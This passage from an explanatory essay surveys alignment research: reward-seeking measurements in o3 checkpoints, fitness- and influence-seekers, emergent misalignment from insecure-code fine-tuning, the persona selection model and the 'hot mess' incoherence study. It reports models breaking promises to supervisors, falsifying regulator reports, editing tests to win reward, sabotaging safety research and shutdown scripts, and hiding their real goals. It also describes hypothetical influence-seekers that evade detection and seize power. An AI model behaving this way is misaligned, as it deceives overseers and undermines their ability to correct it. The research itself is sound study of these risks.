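To check the method, the team trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measurement correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On other tasks, it worked less well for the version meant to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this mainly to the original model, which already favoured the grader and was hard to retrain.

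They then measured four checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 that used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more often as training went on, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the results were mixed on the other two.

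A further experiment gave the model more reason to resist. It had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. At an early checkpoint, the first copy broke its promise 40 percent of the time and the second 24 percent. Late in training, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The pattern was similar in another test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

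The team also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where the models could get reward by modifying the test files. Modifying these files is almost exactly the policy of altering the tests in the simple example of a reward-maximising agent.

| Comparison | Gap before or early | Gap after or late |
|---|---|---|
| o3 during its training run, breaking a promise | 16 | 78 |
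| gpt-oss-120b before and after learning to hack, coding style | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 before and after learning to hack, coding style | 2 | 15 |

The gaps are in percentage points. The coding-style gaps are for comprehensions on short programming tasks, averaged over the grader's three opponents. The invented documents never mentioned the particular hacks, so the two Redwood models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit a test file. Redwood had separately noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5, which is consistent with the measurements.

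### What the gap supports

These results are the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a system pursue what its grader rewards. They count against the expectation that reward would remain a minor influence, at least in this training run and on these tasks. Whether the late o3 checkpoint kept an explicit promise depended mainly on what it believed the grader would reward. Højmark and colleagues cite other supporting findings, including Anthropic's discovery of internal representations of the grader in Claude Fable 5. Suppressing these representations changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

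The results also fit Turner's account of how reward works, in which a model that already knows about graders will sometimes reason about them, and training will strengthen the habit when it earns reward. Sensitivity to the grader should then start out modest and grow with training, as it did in the o3 run. The reward-maximiser model does not explain why the gap was small early in the run, or why it was only 15 points in a model that had learned to edit its tests. The results do not refute Turner's 2025 prediction either, though the two Redwood models come close to doing so. They had learned to get reward by editing the files that decided it, but the evidence comes from coding tasks, and Turner asked for a clear preference for reward over the task in many different settings. Most of the choices the study measured concerned matters such as quotation marks, where a model could please the grader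 without giving anything up.

Inferring a system's motives from a large gap is harder. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to avoid modification or gain influence later. A model might instead want to complete its task and treat the grader's standards as the definition of completing it. Such a model would also side with the grader against users, though it might have no interest in a reward it could get without doing any task. In one of the study's examples, a late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number, noticed stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. That answer is wrong for the user, but it is compatible with any of these motives.

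The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in their method. Training a model on invented documents may change more than the intended belief, and the models did not always recall the documents while they worked. The documents about one party might also be more convincing than those about another, although this would not explain why the gap grew from earlier to later checkpoints, which were trained on the same documents. The team examined other explanations, such as the later checkpoints' longer reasoning, but none accounted for the growth. The evidence for that growth still comes from a single training run, on mostly short and simple tasks.

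### From reward-seekers to fitness-seekers

A grader gap can therefore arise from several motives. In January 2026, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* had already argued that reward was only one of the goals a trained system might adopt. The paper describes a sequence in which an action earns reward, the reward contributes to the return, the return determines how strongly training reinforces the action, and reinforced behaviour influences what the system does after deployment. A system that aimed at any point in this sequence could do equally well in training, so researchers have no special reason to expect it to aim at reward. The paper calls all such systems fitness-seekers, by analogy with biological fitness.

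One kind of reward-seeker seeks a high reward for the current episode, which is the set of actions that share a reward. A second kind seeks a high return on only the single action it is taking. The two behave alike if one reward arrives at the end of an episode, as is usual for language models, but the second may be less dangerous. It would find it almost impossible to take over anything by itself, since one action is rarely enough. A third kind, the influence-seeker, tries to keep affecting what the AI does in deployment, and will give up reward if that helps it survive selection.

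Developers could honestly offer a system complete control over its own training process inside a sealed computer, and tell it that they will not deploy it if it misuses that control. In theory, a reward-seeker would set its reward to the maximum, because it does not care what happens afterwards. An influence-seeker would decline, because accepting would end its influence. Redwood Research therefore expects developers to notice pure reward-seekers fairly early. It worries that they will then train away the visible misbehaviour until only influence-seekers remain, which are harder to detect and more likely to seize power when they can. The test depends on the system believing the offer, because a reward-seeker that suspected a trick might also decline.

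The wider category of fitness-seekers still assumes an agent that pursues a goal across many situations, but not that the goal is reward. In Collingwood's terms, it replaces the question "Will the agent seize its reward?" with a prior one, "Which part of the selection process does the agent pursue?" Redwood Research does not claim that training must produce such an agent. A loose collection of habits and narrower motives might score just as well. A system that has only learned to write fixed answers into its programs does not count as a fitness-seeker.

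This revision is more orderly than the piecemeal adjustments Kuhn associated with a paradigm in crisis, because every new kind of agent comes from the same account of how training selects behaviour. But it makes behaviour in training even less informative about motives. If an influence-seeker thought graders would decide whether it was deployed, it would follow their preferences and show a large grader gap without wanting reward for its own sake.

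## Emergent misalignment: a failure that surveyed researchers did not expect

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after developers train a language model on one narrow kind of bad example. Researchers came across it while studying something else, whereas wireheading came from a theory. The training that produced emergent misalignment involved no reward.

### Six thousand insecure programs

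Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts the discovery at Truthful AI, a small Berkeley non-profit that Owain Evans directs. Evans's team wanted to know whether language models can describe habits they picked up in training. The team fine-tuned some models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to prefer risky gambles. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although the examples never used the word "risk".

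The team next fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. The model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100, a reasonable score, but it also rated its alignment at only 40. Jan Betley, one of the researchers, told his wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. It refused. The team then tried innocuous questions, such as what to do when bored, and some of the answers recommended taking expired medication, killing a husband or enslaving humanity.

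The team first reported the result in February 2025 and extended it in *Nature* in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The training set had 6,000 programming requests, each paired with a reply that consisted only of code with a security hole. In one, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code copies the file but also lets anyone on the computer alter it. Nothing in the examples mentions security. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code on more than 80 percent of new programming tasks.

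To look for wider effects, the researchers asked eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They used GPT-4o to score the answers for harm and discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and lower for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, showed almost no effect unless the researchers asked it to answer in code. Evans suspects that the effect requires a model to understand why the training examples are bad, which means noticing the security hole and recognising that a rather naive user did not ask for it and may come to harm.

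Betley and colleagues ran three controls. In one, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. In another, models were trained on the same insecure code, but the user in the examples had asked for it, say for a class on computer security. These models mostly did not become misaligned either, so insecure code alone cannot explain the result. The researchers hypothesised that the intent behind the code matters, as far as a model can infer it from the examples.

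The third control used "jailbroken" models, which the researchers had fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. These models complied with such requests but seldom gave malicious answers to harmless questions. The insecure-code models still usually refused harmful requests, but they gave malicious answers to harmless questions more often than the jailbroken models did.

Emergent misalignment also appeared after training on data that contained no code. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue about 15,000 sequences of numbers. Its continuations often included 666 or 911. The researchers then removed the instruction and trained a fresh copy on the numbers. This copy gave misaligned answers, most often when the questions had the same format as the training examples. Numbers that GPT-4o had produced without the evil instruction had almost no such effect.

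### What researchers had expected

Before publishing, Evans's team surveyed researchers who did not know the results, to find out whether AI safety researchers could have predicted them. Each respondent read a long list of possible experimental outcomes, with the real ones mixed in, and judged how surprising each would be. According to Evans's announcement, reproduced in the blog post *On Emergent Misalignment*, the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a later paper on the same effect, describes the respondents as experts and the survey as pre-registered, meaning that the team had recorded its plan in advance.

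Respondents to the survey only had to recognise the result as likely, which is easier than thinking of it themselves. Evans has called it "a little survey", though, so it can show that surprise was common but not how rare the exceptions were.

The survey was most useful after publication, when many people said the result was obvious and Evans could reply that researchers asked beforehand had not expected it. A few people had some claim to have anticipated it. One commentator, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted the result and was still surprised by it, though he had made the vaguer prediction that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others. Another, who posts as Roon, was surprised by how far the behaviour spread from bad code but not by the general phenomenon, because he already thought of chatbots as characters drawn from the text they had learned from. Eliezer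 Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have predicted the result. He thought it might be the best AI news of the year so far, since it suggested that training had linked a model's good qualities together.

In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Evans said he knew of no theoretical model or conceptual argument that had predicted the result.

The referees for *Nature* disagreed about whether the result was surprising. In the published *Peer Review File*, one of them called the step from insecure code to misanthropy very surprising. Another thought that earlier work explained it. Researchers had shown in 2024 that a language model's refusals depend on a single direction in its internal activity, so narrow training might easily undo them everywhere. The same referee also suggested that the model might have inferred a hidden objective from the code and carried it into ordinary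 conversation, which would be a case of goal misgeneralisation.

Betley and colleagues answered that whether a model refuses harmful requests is a separate matter from whether it answers harmless questions maliciously. Results from the jailbroken models support this. On goal misgeneralisation, they replied that the behaviour did not seem directed at any goal, and mentioned a test in which telling the model that it would gain or lose points made no important difference. A reward-maximiser should be very sensitive to that. Their reply is less decisive against a broad definition like Shah and colleagues', which requires only that behaviour fit some unintended goal. But apart from simply being bad, it is hard to name a goal served by both praising Nazis and recommending expired pills.

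### How large the effect is

The 20 percent figure comes from eight questions that the researchers had selected. On a larger set, the rate for GPT-4o was 5.9 percent. The sceptical referee pointed out that on questions fixed in advance, every other model in the original manuscript had a rate of about 3 percent or less. The referee thought this too weak to support talk of misaligned personas, particularly because the researchers had sampled answers at a setting that makes a model's output more varied.

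Betley and colleagues replied that GPT-4.1 did much worse than GPT-4o on the pre-registered questions, and that less varied sampling did not remove the effect. They also argued that the exact rate matters little, since a model that tells users to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it does so only a few percent of the time. They are right about safety, but the rate matters more for a theory of what happened to the model, because a model that is malicious in one answer out of twenty has not simply become malicious. Evans describes the result as a mixture, in which the old helpful character sometimes answers and various bad ones sometimes do.

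Later work has mostly strengthened the result. Other teams fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, with very little incoherence. They found the effect in models from three families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the rate generally rose with size. Training GPT-4.1 on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security produced misalignment rates of 40 to 51 percent. Researchers at OpenAI found that about three quarters of the programming examples had to be insecure before misalignment appeared, but only a quarter of the medical examples had to be bad. They largely reversed the misalignment by training on a small number of good examples, even from another subject. But language models generated most of these datasets, and when the OpenAI team used incorrect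 answers written by people, misalignment was strongly correlated with incoherence.

The way researchers count misaligned answers may also exaggerate how broad the change is. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* points out that a model trained on risky financial advice may answer "What is your wish?" with more risky financial advice. A judge will mark this as misaligned, but the model has only overfitted to its training topic. On this view, "emergent misalignment" should apply only when a model takes on a generally misaligned character. The objection is weaker for the original experiment, where a model trained on insecure code expressed a wish to enslave humanity, a topic that doesn't come up in such code.

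The sceptical referee also doubted that anyone would train a commercial model on insecure code. But Evans told 80,000 Hours about a case that arose outside any experiment. Anthropic internally uses "helpful-only" models, which answer every request, to measure what its systems could do without safeguards. Some of these models turned out to have malicious tendencies of their own, which the company hadn't known about while using them.

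### The persona selection model

A year after the first report, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic set out a theory in *The Persona Selection Model* that would lead one to expect roughly this result. They did not claim to have invented the theory, and traced its main ideas to several writers from 2022 onwards.

The account starts with pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. To continue a story about two rivals for a job, the model has to represent what each wants and believes. It therefore learns to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional villains and AI systems.

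Developers then give the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", and the model continues the Assistant's part. At this stage, the Assistant is one more character whose lines the model predicts. Further training, called post-training, raises the probability of responses the developers like. According to the theory, this mostly refines the model's picture of who the Assistant is, rather than building a new agent from nothing.

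Each training example therefore works as evidence about the Assistant. If the Assistant gives response y to request x, training favours the kinds of character who would respond that way. Marks and colleagues discuss a strict version of this idea, in which fine-tuning works like updating probabilities on evidence. To see what this implies, suppose that a model begins with three hypotheses about the Assistant, and that the table gives the chance that each character would put an unrequested security hole in a program.

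| Character | Chance of adding a hole | Probability at first | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 1% | 90% | 25% | 0.8% |
| Careless | 20% | 9% | 50% | 30.5% |
| Malicious | 90% | 1% | 25% | 68.7% |

Each new probability is the old one multiplied by that character's chance of adding a security hole, then rescaled so that the column sums to 100 percent. The malicious character soon becomes the most likely, and a malicious character will also give malicious advice about husbands and boredom. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would probably have supplied it, so the example would not change the probabilities. This is why training on the same code does so little harm when the request gives a benign reason. Developers now use this effect deliberately in a technique called inoculation prompting, where they change the request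 in a training example so that an undesirable response becomes acceptable. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

Under the strict version, the same calculation makes the malicious character nearly certain after 6,000 examples. Contrary to this prediction, GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers most of the time. Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict version is probably too strong.

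OpenAI's researchers also found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that was stronger in misaligned versions of the model. They could increase the misalignment by strengthening this pattern and reduce it by weakening the pattern. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in its pre-training text. This suggests that fine-tuning drew on a type of character that the model already represented.

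Betley and colleagues' tests on base models, which have had only pre-training, fit this too. One base model showed emergent misalignment despite having had no safety training, which suggests that the effect is not just a reversal of that training. The test was imperfect because the base model answered everything in code. The researchers had to embed their questions in a web program, where it is sometimes hard to tell a misaligned answer from an insecure one.

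Evans gives a similar explanation in terms of simplicity. An assistant that is kind and honest about everything except Python would be a very strange character, and pre-training text contains few such characters but plenty of thoroughly bad ones. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports measurements that support this. Models can learn the narrow behaviour by itself, but the general solution is more stable and efficient.

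### Objections, and what its authors leave open

The persona account was published a year after the result, so it didn't predict it. If the model had stayed pleasant while writing bad code, a defender of the account could have said that careless programmers far outnumber malicious ones, so the model had sensibly inferred carelessness. In the table's terms, if a careless programmer were as likely as a malicious one to add a hole, the careless character would stay nine times as probable as the malicious one however many examples the model saw. Nobody measured these chances before the experiment. The theory does explain the pattern of results across the controls better than any rival so far, which is harder to do in hindsight than explaining one result. Researchers can also use it to make some predictions before running an experiment. For example, a model trained to say that it doesn't know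 its confidential instructions should become more willing to lie elsewhere than one trained to say that it can't reveal them.

The largest question that Marks and colleagues leave open is whether the Assistant accounts for everything an AI system does. At one extreme, the underlying network might have alien goals and only play the part of the Assistant. At the other, it might be like an operating system that runs personas but has no goals. In between, training might add a simple mechanism for switching between personas. If developers trained a system to keep users engaged, it might learn to change persona whenever a user's interest flagged. It would then pursue engagement even though no persona had that goal.

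One of their experiments counts against the view that a trained model only predicts text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a probability exercise and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model completed the message with the result that led to the exercise in 88 percent of cases, and with the other result in 1 percent. Across many variants of the test, the base model chose the two results almost equally often. The Assistant's preferences had apparently influenced how the model completed the user's message.

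Marks and colleagues also concede that reinforcement learning can produce agents without personas. Programs that started with random play have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without imitating human games. As developers do more reinforcement learning on language models, the persona account could become less accurate, though the researchers did not find that this happened during 2025.

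### Questions about character

The persona account directs attention to things that matter little if an AI system is a reward-maximiser:

- What does the training text say about AI? Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and others, who added extra descriptions of badly behaved AI to pre-training data and got a worse-behaved assistant. Extra descriptions of well-behaved AI had the opposite effect.
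- What does a response imply about whoever would give it? Two responses can earn the same reward and teach different lessons about the Assistant's honesty.
- What happens if developers train a model to deny having emotions? It might learn that the Assistant has none, or that the Assistant conceals them.
- Could a character resent its treatment? Marks and colleagues suggest treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does, partly because a model might otherwise portray it as vengeful.

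A researcher who thinks in terms of reward could see some relevance in the first question, since text about AI might teach a model that graders exist and what they like. The other three would seem to her to be about style. In Collingwood's terms, they presuppose that there is a character to ask about, but not that reward is unimportant, because post-training often uses reward to select the character.

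### Reward hacks that spread

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment that involved both reward and character. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the company's researchers trained a Claude model with something close to their normal reinforcement learning on programming tasks, but included some tasks where the model could get a high score by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to programming. When the researchers used it as a coding assistant on real safety research, it sometimes tried to sabotage the work. When asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that its real goal was to maximise reward and that people would not like this, then answered that it wanted to be helpful and harmless.

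Anthropic also found that telling the model during training that hacking was allowed prevented the spread, even though the model still learned to hack.

The cheating is ordinary reward hacking, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had predicted. The effect of permission is harder to explain by reward alone, because a hack earns the same reward whether or not the instructions allow it. If reward were all that mattered, the two versions of the training should have produced much the same system. On the persona account they should differ, because a character who takes the shortcut is dishonest only if doing so goes against instructions.

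So the two accounts fit together, at least for this experiment. Reward explains which behaviour training strengthened, and the persona account explains which other behaviours came with it. The older picture's claim that training selects for reward survives. The evidence is more ambiguous for its stronger claim, that the trained system has reward as its goal. The model wrote that reward was its real goal, but, as Turner had pointed out, a model may write such things because it is imitating stories about AI. Measurements of reward-seeking like those of Højmark and colleagues could help show how far the model's behaviour follows the grader, but a model playing a character that craves reward would follow the grader too.

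Misalignment does not always spread, either. In their replies in the *Peer Review File*, Betley and colleagues mention that OpenAI's researchers had fine-tuned models on reward hacking in real programming tasks, which increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not produce broad misalignment. A defender of the persona account could argue that these hacks implied a narrower kind of dishonesty. But that is an explanation after the fact unless someone can predict which hacks imply which character.

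### Surprise without a theory

Emergent misalignment comes closer than most results in the field to Kuhn's description of an anomaly, because Evans's team recorded what researchers expected. But an anomaly violates an expectation that comes from a paradigm, and the idea of a reward-maximising agent gave researchers no expectation here. It concerns agents trained on a reward, whereas the model in the experiment had learned by imitating examples. Most respondents probably assumed more loosely that a model trained to write bad code would learn to write bad code. Machine-learning researchers who had never heard of wireheading would have assumed the same.

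Some evidence suggests that older ideas narrowed what researchers looked for. The referee who found the result surprising observed that the literature on misalignment concentrates on systems that would harm people as a means to something else, such as the system's own survival. Some of the fine-tuned model's answers expressed pleasure in human suffering for its own sake, which the referee thought researchers had understudied. A reward-maximising agent has reason to harm people who get in its way but no reason to enjoy it, so researchers who had such an agent in mind would have been unlikely to look for cruelty.

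The model's refusal to answer the napalm question is also suggestive, because refusing dangerous requests is a standard safety test, and this model passed it while giving murderous answers to harmless questions. But the test assumes that danger comes from malicious users, an assumption that has little to do with reward.

The theory that now best explains the result had been available in the field since 2022, which counts against the idea that researchers were blind to this kind of failure. Alignment researchers had written about language models as simulators of characters, and some had speculated that training a model to be good might make its evil opposite easier to bring out. They could discuss these ideas freely, but had not made them precise enough to predict that training a model on insecure code would lead it to praise Hitler. The field also did not resist the finding once it appeared.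 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of alignment research, had supported two of the paper's authors. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all published follow-up work, and the original paper had 72 citations within about seven months.

Researchers could probably have found the effect earlier, since later datasets produced it in quite small models. They found it by accident, which suggests that no theory in the field, whether about reward or personas, was good enough for them to work out where to look.

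## The "hot mess" study: are failures the pursuit of a wrong goal or inconsistency?

After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to some questions and ordinary answers to most. A reward-maximising agent should be more consistent, because its fixed objective gives it a reason to keep choosing whatever serves that objective. In 2026 a group of researchers measured how consistent the failures of AI systems are. This required a definition of error, and much of the argument since has been about that definition.

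### The assumption of coherence

The study grew out of an essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher. He pointed out that the usual argument about misaligned superintelligence rests on an unstated assumption that a very intelligent machine will pursue one well-defined goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. He called this "supercoherence" and doubted it, because people seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet and are often a "hot mess" of shifting and self-defeating aims. He proposed that greater intelligence tends to make behaviour less coherent.

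Sohl-Dickstein's evidence was a small survey. Volunteers listed 60 animals, people, institutions and machine-learning models. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Within each category, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. However, the people who ranked coherence disagreed widely, and Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that intelligent creatures may look incoherent only because people understand fewer of their actions. He also granted that a system could become more effective while becoming less coherent. If its capability grew tenfold while the share it applied coherently fell by half, it would be about five times as effective.

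### Splitting the error

Sohl-Dickstein, now at Anthropic, and others replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The researchers defined incoherence as total variance divided by total error over a set of questions, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

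Suppose an office needs 10 boxes of paper, and three AI systems each place the order many times. The error of an order is the square of the difference between the number of boxes ordered and 10.

| What the system orders | Average order | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 half the time, 12 half the time | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
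| 10 three times in four, 14 once in four | 11 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

All three have the same error. Hägele and colleagues would liken the system that always orders 12 to classic misalignment, the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. They would liken the one that wavers between 8 and 12 to a hot mess. Averaging several attempts reduces only the scatter. The average of four orders from the wavering system has a variance of 1 instead of 4, while the average of four orders of 12 is still 12. When the researchers averaged up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, variance fell in the same way. They noted that averaging is often impractical for a system that acts in the world, because such a system usually can't undo an action and try again.

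The letters A and C have no average, so for multiple-choice questions the researchers used versions of the same split that work with probabilities. For programming tasks, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed, and the target was to pass them all.

### Reasoning length, difficulty and size

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, which runs up to 32 billion parameters. They answered graduate-level science questions (the GPQA benchmark) and general-knowledge questions (MMLU). They also attempted 500 software repairs and answered questions such as whether they would accept changes to their objectives. Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 attempts at each task. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

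Their firmest finding is that, on every kind of task, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Because models also reason longer on harder questions, the researchers compared attempts at the same question, dividing them at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much more incoherent. Models became slightly less incoherent when their settings allowed more reasoning, except for Sonnet 4.

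The results on model size were mixed. The researchers sorted the MMLU questions into groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. On the easiest group, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones. On the hardest group, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models showed no rise on the hardest questions. Larger models made fewer errors throughout, but where incoherence rose, a larger share of their errors was inconsistent.

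The team also tried to build a mesa-optimiser deliberately, by training small networks (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues took this to mean that larger networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

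### Industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues inferred from these results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In a blog post about the study, they imagined an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Although the researchers set out to question the model of a single-minded agent, they did not reject the older worries about reward. They divide bias further into two parts, which roughly match failures of inner and outer alignment. They expect better models to shrink the inner part, along with variance. A better model does not reduce the outer part, which comes from a badly chosen training objective. If the office's purchasing system had been trained on a reward for ordering 12 boxes, perfect training would leave an error of 4, all of it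 bias. The researchers therefore argue that badly specified goals and reward hacking, a problem from the 2016 list, now deserve more attention relative to the problem of restraining a perfect optimiser.

### Is a mostly correct model incoherent?

Critics first objected to the study's use of the word "incoherence". In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the online critic RobertM complained that the study switches between the word's technical and ordinary senses. In the technical sense, a model that is almost always right counts as highly incoherent if its rare mistakes are scattered, and a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. Another commentator pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random, so a perfect player could look incoherent.

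Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the broken model. He replied that the measure was meant to describe the make-up of a model's errors, not their number. He thought it reassuring if a model's few errors are mostly scatter, because any unwanted goal it pursues is then unlikely to be the same from one occasion to the next. A co-author conceded that the word "incoherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The authors revised the blog post, and much of the revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

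In October 2026, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues showed in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that the problem lies in the score as well as the word. They ran made-up answers through the study's own code. A model that chose the correct option eight times out of nine scored 1.000, the maximum, while one that chose the same wrong option equally often scored 0.125. When each attempt yields a single letter, as in the study's comparisons of model size, the score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer divided by the number of wrong answers.

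This can produce a rising trend even when models are becoming steadier. Suppose two models each answer ten questions ten times. The smaller model always gives the same wrong answer to four of the questions and gets each of the other six right eight times out of ten. The larger model gets each question right nine times out of ten.

| Model | Wrong answers out of 100 | Departures from its usual answer | Incoherence |
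|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 52 | 12 | 0.23 |
| Larger | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The larger model makes fewer errors and changes its answer less often, yet its incoherence is more than four times as high. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data with four other measures, such as how often two attempts at a question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in all three families. RobertM had already argued that most of the study's experiments showed incoherence staying level or falling with size. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three settings showed a clear rise. But one of those two was his 2023 survey of opinions, and the other used networks far smaller than any language model, so the claim that incoherence rises with size now has little support.

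### Why longer attempts scatter more

The reanalysis dealt with model size, so it doesn't undermine the finding about length. One commentator called that finding trivial, since any system makes more mistakes on harder tasks and there is no reason to expect a wrong goal to show up more often on them. But a hard question can also lead a model to the same wrong answer every time, just as a common misconception can lead people to repeat the same mistake.

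A second objection, harder to dismiss, is that a long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one can. The scatter would then come from the questions themselves and reveal little about the models. Comparing attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty, but it doesn't rule out this possibility.

Another commentator argued that the measure lumps together three failures with different remedies. During a long task, a model may lose track of something it read near the beginning. It may never look for information that would have revealed a danger. Or it may take everything into account and still choose badly because its values are wrong for that situation. The commentator proposed repeating failed attempts with the relevant information inserted just before the decision, and then with an explicit chance to ask for more information.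 Any failures that remained would probably be failures of values. The proposal is sensible because variance measures how much attempts differ without identifying the cause. A model with wrong values might also choose badly every time, which would count as bias.

### Hidden aims

RobertM also objected that the study rules out, by assumption, systems that hide their aims. Such a system would behave well on a benchmark, apart from ordinary mistakes, and act on its real aim only when it had something to gain. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer fits the framework easily, because it consistently brings about an outcome nobody wanted, which the framework counts as bias. That is true of a schemer that acts during the test, but one that is still waiting adds nothing to the bias, and its scattered mistakes would make it look like a harmless hot mess. The revised blog post acknowledges that needing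 a known correct answer limits what the method can reveal about hidden objectives.

The two sides also disagree about what training will produce. Hägele and colleagues argue that very few of the ways a complex system could behave amount to optimising a fixed objective, so nobody should expect an optimiser without considerable effort. RobertM answered that very few of them amount to writing grammatical English either, yet companies build systems that do, and that these companies are now putting considerable effort into building systems that can carry out long tasks. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the comparison with grammar. He said the companies are trying to reduce total error and are putting no real pressure on how the remaining error divides between bias and variance. He also defended extrapolating from today's models, since measured trends have often held as AI systems grew and he trusts them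 more than thought experiments.

### The agent in the definition of error

The study does test part of the older picture. If a capable agent has a fixed wrong goal, its failures should look alike, as they did when the CoinRun agent kept running past the coin. Scattered failures are some evidence that a model is not such an agent, though only on the tasks where researchers found them.

The study cannot show whether a model wants reward. Hägele and colleagues believed that on their tasks the training objective matched what people intended. A system that wanted reward and one that wanted to be helpful would therefore both have tried to give the correct answer. Both would have failed only for lack of skill, so separating bias from variance would not distinguish them.

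Bias is also not the same thing as a wrong goal. The system that always orders 12 boxes may have the goal of ordering 12, or it may have misread the catalogue. RobertM made this point about the small networks that imitated an optimiser, whose bias was high because they could not follow the optimiser's path, not because they had a different goal. Sohl-Dickstein said he was confused by the distinction between ability and propensity, since a propensity is just a tendency to behave in some way. On that usage, the split between bias and variance describes only behaviour, and likening bias to the pursuit of a wrong objective requires the further assumption that an agent with a goal produced the error. That assumption brings the reward-maximiser model, or something close to it, into the interpretation of the results.

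The calculation itself requires fewer assumptions, but Hägele and colleagues note that bias is "only defined relative to a target", which may be an answer key, a set of tests or the lowest point of a function. In Collingwood's terms, anyone who asks what share of an error is bias presupposes that there was a right answer. When the researchers removed the answer options from their safety questions, they could still measure how much the answers varied, but they had no good way to measure bias. Emergent misalignment appeared in answers to open-ended questions like these.

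Researchers can measure a model's consistency without a target answer. Graham and colleagues asked models 175 short questions 20 times each, and had another language model sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once. They chose clear questions that mattered, because a perfectly coherent system may vary its answers when a question is ambiguous or when it doesn't care about the answer. They cite models that sabotaged a script meant to shut them down, apparently to preserve themselves. The resistance largely disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task.

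On these questions, 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models held the equivalent of 1.06 positions on average. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code held about 2.4, and when asked to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities. Its score on a mathematics test had also fallen by 16 percentage points, so some of the contradiction may come from lost ability. Even so, the result fits poorly with the idea that such training gives a model one new goal, and with any version of the persona account in which it gives the model one new character.

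## Gradual disempowerment: harm without one misaligned agent

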